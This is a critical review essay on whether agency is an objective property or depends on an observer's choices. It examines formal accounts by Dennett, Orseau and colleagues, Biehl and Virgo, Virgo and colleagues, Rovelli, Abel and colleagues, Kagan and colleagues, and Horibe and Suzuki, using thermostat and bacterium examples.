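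On this view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well enough to be worth taking. Whether it does is still a matter of fact. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If "it is looking for food" compresses the record of a bacterium's movements, it would do so even if there were no biologists. Dennett also allowed that two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that both can be real, so there need not be a single best description.

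### A probability that something is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of stances into a calculation. It starts from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

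A *device* description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs. An *agent* description gives a goal, and derives the outputs by working out how best to reach it. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, assign to the outputs we observed, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If we start from even odds, then

$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,\text{observations}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

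Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one for a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one for an agent. When it took a clumsy route to a distant balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36, the odds for an agent were higher still, at almost 100,000 to one, because a balloon that far away is hard to reach by simple reactions.

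On another path, the triangle set off toward the magenta balloon, turned around, and went to the green one. The odds are about 700 trillion to one for an agent if the agent descriptions allow changes of goal, but the figures of Orseau and colleagues imply odds of about a trillion to one for a device if they don't. So whether the same path seems to be overwhelming evidence for an agent or for a device depends on which agent descriptions are allowed.

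The set of device descriptions matters just as much. If it includes every computer program, one of those programs takes a goal and works out the best way to reach it. Any agent can then also be described as a device, with a fixed penalty for including that program, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a certain limit, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for computing time as well. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the computing time their planning takes, so almost anything may then look like an agent, and they suggest penalising agents to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also assume that someone has already identified the system, its inputs and its outputs.

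### Consistent beliefs and goals

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo ask whether we can assign beliefs and a goal to a system's physical states without contradiction, rather than which description predicts best. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard type of decision problem in which the world has a hidden state, the decision-maker receives only signals that depend on it, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

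One way to define agency is to interpret a system as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the state of the environment is hidden. The interpretation assigns each internal state of the system a set of probabilities for the hidden state. It is consistent if these probabilities change according to Bayes' theorem whenever the system receives a signal, and if the system's output is always the best choice given those probabilities. On this definition, an agent is a system paired with a POMDP that we can interpret it as solving.

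In their example, the system's whole internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula updates $m$ after each signal. We can interpret $m$ as the probability that the hidden world is in the first of its two states. Suppose $m$ is 0.5, so the output is 2. In the POMDP, the hidden world now has a 45% chance of being in its first state at the next step. The first signal arrives 90% of the time in that state and 40% of the time in the other. If it arrives, Bayes' theorem gives

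$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.45}{0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.55} = 0.648$$

and the formula does change $m$ from 0.5 to 0.648.

The hidden world doesn't have to exist, because consistency depends only on the system itself. This lets the theory cover agents with false beliefs, but it also makes consistency too easy. For any deterministic system, the hidden world can be an exact copy of the system that receives the same signals, and the reward can be one point whenever the output is the one the system produces in that state. The system's state then determines the copy's state, and every output earns a point. So every deterministic system, even a broken thermostat that never switches on, solves some POMDP.

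A preference for short descriptions would probably exclude this interpretation, since its POMDP repeats the whole description of the system. But applying that preference again means comparing descriptions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to the same research programme on "as-if" agency, but interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states.

### Regulators and their models

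In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They proved the claim in the title only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version for all regulators, but their version requires an observer.

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls to 19 °C, turns it off when the room reaches 21 °C, and leaves it as it is at 20 °C. The room warms one degree per step with the heater on and cools one degree per step with it off. An observer decides that the goal is to stay between 19 and 21 °C. If the heater is on at 19 °C, the thermostat and the room keep cycling through four joint states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, and off at 20.

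So whenever the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20 °C. We can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at one of these temperatures, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. With the heater on, the next reading must be 20 or 21 °C. If it is 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", and that reading is consistent with the belief we assigned to "off".

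In general, let $G$ be the set of joint states that satisfy the goal. A *regulating set* $R$ is a nonempty part of $G$ that the joint system never leaves once it is inside. For a regulator in state $x$ and an environment in state $y$, Virgo and colleagues define

$$\text{belief}(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in R\}, \qquad \text{goal}(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in G\}$$

They prove that $R$ is a regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, at least one state has a possible belief, and every belief implies that the goal is met. So we can interpret any successful regulator as having a model of its environment, although the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" never changes.

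The observer has to choose what counts as the regulator, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. If we relax the thermostat's goal to between 18 and 22 °C, we can use a larger regulating set, in which "on" means that the room is between 18 and 21 °C. The belief we attribute to the thermostat is then vaguer, although the thermostat itself hasn't changed. We can also say that the room regulates the thermostat, because the definition treats the two alike except for a convention about the order of events.

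Virgo and colleagues still deny that the interpretation is arbitrary, because it depends on real patterns in the dynamics. The thermostat example supports them. If someone wired the thermostat backwards, so that the heater came on at 21 °C and went off at 19 °C, the temperature would always leave the range. No observer could then provide a regulating set for this goal, because none would exist.

### Agents as ignored causes

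In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) takes an agent to be a system whose physical links a description ignores. A physicist who writes "if we compress a gas, it heats up" treats the person pushing the piston as free to push or not. Rovelli points out that wind forcing air down a mountainside compresses it just as well. The person and the wind are both agents in an account of the gas because the account leaves out what causes them to push.

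In this wide sense, a meteorite is an agent in an account of the Moon's surface. Rovelli distinguishes such external agents from *independent agents*, such as humans, whose internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct. An independent agent can choose, which means the same past, described in macroscopic variables, can lead to several macroscopic futures. This is compatible with determinism because each macrostate contains many microstates. But choosing among $N$ futures produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and Rovelli asks where this information comes from.

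His answer is a model with two parts. A hot system $A$, at temperature $T_a$, is the agent. The cold system $W$, at temperature $T_w$, is the world, and consists of $N$ smaller systems that normally share their energy equally. Every so often $A$ interacts with one of them and, on average, passes it some heat $Q$. For a while, that one has more energy than the rest. Which one it will be doesn't follow from the macroscopic past, so one of $N$ possible futures has come about. Heat has also flowed from hot to cold, which raises entropy. Rovelli requires this increase to cover the information, so in ordinary units

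$$k \ln N < Q\left(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_a}\right)$$

With $A$ at 310 K and $W$ at 300 K, a choice between two futures needs at least $8.9 \times 10^{-20}$ joules of heat, about 31 times the work Szilard's engine extracts per cycle. A choice among 1,024 futures needs ten times as much. If the temperatures are equal, no choice is possible.

The model explains why choices affect the future and not the past, since heat flows from hot to cold in only one direction of time. It doesn't explain much about what distinguishes agents from other systems. The system $A$ has no sensors and no goal, and a warm rock that occasionally passes heat to one of many cold pebbles would seem to qualify as an agent.

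Barzegar and colleagues similarly object that Rovelli's notion covers every interacting system and is so thin that it adds nothing to the word "interaction". They are right about external agents but overlook his narrower category of independent agents. The problem with that category is that it depends on what we can reconstruct. A bacterium would stop being an independent agent once biologists had a good enough model of it. Rovelli's account also implies that if someone's values are enough to predict what they do, their choices produce no new information, so the most principled people would be the least independent agents.

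Barzegar and colleagues propose instead that an agent is an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They count sorting incoming data into categories as modelling. They admit that even a single electron could in principle qualify, if it categorised its surroundings using its position and spin. They also call their account perspectival, since what counts as an agent depends on the theory used to describe it. An atom can be an agent in a theory that treats it as several particles, but not in one that treats it as a single unit.

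### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues give the most general argument that agency is relative to an observer. They start from conditions similar to those of Barandiaran and colleagues, but divide them into four, and argue that each depends on a frame, meaning a set of prior choices.

The most familiar of these choices is where to draw the system's boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. We could draw the boundary of a learning program to include its random number generator, or to include only the last few layers of its neural network. Quantities such as the program's best strategy can change with the boundary.

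An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wing flapping, but a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball hits it. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents*, where the choice of causal variables can determine whether a model contains an agent.

The third claim concerns goals. We can describe any system with outputs as pursuing one. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem also arises mathematically, because if every outcome earns zero reward, every behaviour maximises reward. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.

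Whether a system adapts also depends on the standard used. A program with a fixed table of responses adapts if any change of output counts, because it does different things in different situations. But it doesn't adapt by a stricter standard that requires the table to change.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof as next steps. The missing definition and proof matter because the conclusion is about *any* measurement of agency, while the four claims are about "nearly all" agents, "cases" that exist, "nearly all" systems and "many" systems. Suppose we have already chosen what counts as a doorstop's inputs and outputs, and its output never changes. The doorstop then fails to adapt by every standard, so it is not an agent in any frame that shares this boundary.

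The argument is better evidence that someone must make a choice than that the choice is arbitrary. In the on-chip version of Maxwell's demon, for example, only one division of the four states gave parts that never jump at the same moment. Nothing comparable seems to exist for goals, so the third claim is the strongest.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. This describes a consequence of the view, and isn't a reason to think that the view is false. Their alternative is more interesting. It sorts systems by how they transform an input $I$ into an output $R$ (leaving out a term for random noise):

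- Class I systems react without memory, so $R_t = \alpha_t I_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$ can vary over time but doesn't depend on the input.
- Class II systems can have memory, but apply a fixed transformation, $R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t]$.
- Class III systems change their own transformation in response to what they do, so $R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t]$ and $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$.

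Only Class III systems can be agents, although belonging to this class isn't enough to make a system an agent. If the classes are objective, they at least provide an objective way to show that some systems are not agents.

Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II. But a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or off, so these look like two names for the same device.

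Perhaps the difference is *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's response depends on its history. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 °C responds only to the present temperature, but one that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C has a memory, because at 20 °C the heater may be on or off depending on what came before. Kagan and colleagues treat hysteresis as a sign of memory but never use it to separate the two kinds of thermostat. Doing so would also move most household thermostats to Class II, since they usually have such a gap to stop the heater from constantly switching on and off.

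Adding hysteresis doesn't put the single-threshold thermostat in Class I either. Its output is 1 at both 15 °C and 18 °C, so $\alpha$ would have to change with the input, from 1/15 to 1/18. Kagan and colleagues themselves list thresholding among the Class II transformations. The "thermostat" in their simulation avoids this problem only because its switch follows a timer and ignores the input, so it models a time switch.

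We can even put the two-threshold thermostat in Class III. After it outputs "on", its rule is to stay on until the room reaches 21 °C. After it outputs "off", its rule is to stay off until the room falls to 19 °C. The rule therefore changes in response to the thermostat's own output, as the Class III equations require. The thermostat has a fixed rule with memory if we call the heater's setting a state, but it modifies itself if we call that setting part of the rule.

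The same applies to the main Class III example, an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity. The adjustments follow fixed equations, so if we count the sensitivity as part of the component's state, its overall rule never changes. Parameters may change more slowly than states, but this physical difference is one of degree. Someone has to choose the dividing line, as Abel and colleagues' fourth claim would predict.

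### Relative without being arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues' objection assumes that whatever depends on a frame depends on someone's perspective. But Robertson and Prunkl's point that something can be relative without being subjective applies here too. Someone walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. In the same way, it could be a fact that a thermostat is an agent relative to a particular boundary and goal.

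The difference between two passengers' velocities is the same in every such frame, and the theorem of Virgo and colleagues provides something comparable for agency. The four joint states of the thermostat and the room form a closed cycle whichever of the two we call the regulator, and even if we describe them with different variables. Only the division into beliefs, goals and roles depends on the frame. But many systems that aren't agents also go through closed cycles, such as a planet in a perfectly regular orbit, so the part that doesn't depend on the frame can't distinguish agents from other systems.

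Agency also differs from velocity in that some frames seem better than others. The laws of mechanics hold equally well in every steadily moving frame, so there is no further question about who is really moving. But a frame in which a rock is trying to convince us that it is a rock seems plainly worse than one in which a bacterium is looking for food. Anyone who agrees needs a principle for ranking frames. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, mention predictive or explanatory power as possible criteria but leave the question open.

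### Who observes the observer?

The regress that Barandiaran and colleagues found in observer-drawn boundaries, where every observer needs another, applies equally to goals and beliefs.

The claim that a system becomes an agent because someone interprets it as one faces a serious objection. If it were true, there would have been no agents before the first interpreter, who couldn't have been an agent either, because no one had yet interpreted them as one. Requiring an earlier interpreter for every interpreter leads to an endless series. Two people could perhaps interpret each other, which would replace the series with a circle, but this doesn't explain how the circle began.

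The regress is much weaker against the other views. Orseau and colleagues imagine a mechanical observer, and a program that computes $M_g$ and $M_d$ doesn't have to be an agent. A frame is not an agent either, and Dennett's patterns don't need anyone to notice them. The regress can return if usefulness is the test of a good description, because a description is useful only to someone with a purpose. Judging descriptions by how short they are avoids this, but it requires choosing a language to write them in.

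Rovelli deals with a related problem about time. When one ball hits another, we say that the collision changed the second ball's later motion, although the laws work equally well in reverse. Rovelli argues that anyone who attributes this direction only to how we look at the collision has "simply displaced the problem", because we ourselves can affect the future and not the past, and that too needs a physical explanation. He finds one in the growth of entropy. An observer-relative theory of agency could end the regress in the same way, by explaining observers physically. But we would then have to specify which parts of the world are observers, which looks very much like the original question.

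### Separating the system from the observer

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to give the system and the observer separate roles. In their framework, an observer describes a system with one set of macroscopic variables, while the system may produce its own through a process they call *internal coarse-graining*. In a bacterium, for example, chemical networks condense the states of many molecules into a few signals that control how the flagella move. Horibe and Suzuki use the term "self-referential loop" for a system that compresses its own details and is then guided by the result.

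Such a system can have two gaps. The internal gap is between the state that the system's organisation anticipates and the state that occurs. *E. coli*, for example, turns down genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a loss of oxygen. The external gap is between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them. An agent must have the loop and generate its own constraints rather than receive them from a designer. By these standards, a bacterium is a minimal agent and a human is a maximal one, while a rolling stone and current deep-learning systems are not agents.

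Internal coarse-graining is the most promising part, since it replaces an observer's choice of variables with a physical process, as couplings did for entropy. But it is hard to apply consistently. A Watt governor is a pair of spinning weights that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up, closing its valve. Horibe and Suzuki say the governor does not compress information, because it works by direct physical coupling. Yet the angle of its arms condenses the engine's motion into one number, and they call this angle macroscopic. The signals in a bacterium also result from direct physical coupling, between molecules.

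The external gap is even less suitable as a mark of agency, because a better model can shrink it. Horibe and Suzuki anticipate this, and reply that even a perfect model would leave a difference in how the system's organisation arose. But that makes the system's origin the criterion, rather than the gap. A bacterium that chemists assembled atom by atom would behave exactly like an ordinary one, but would presumably fail the test because someone designed it. Horibe and Suzuki also acknowledge that their information-theoretic measures are still evaluations from outside.

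They do suggest an experiment, which is to change the environment. A system that generates its own constraints should then reorganise itself in ways that a fixed model doesn't predict. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen for *E. coli*, the bacteria evolved a weaker form of their old response. But this took many generations, so the change happened in a lineage, while Horibe and Suzuki's table lists the bacterium as the agent.
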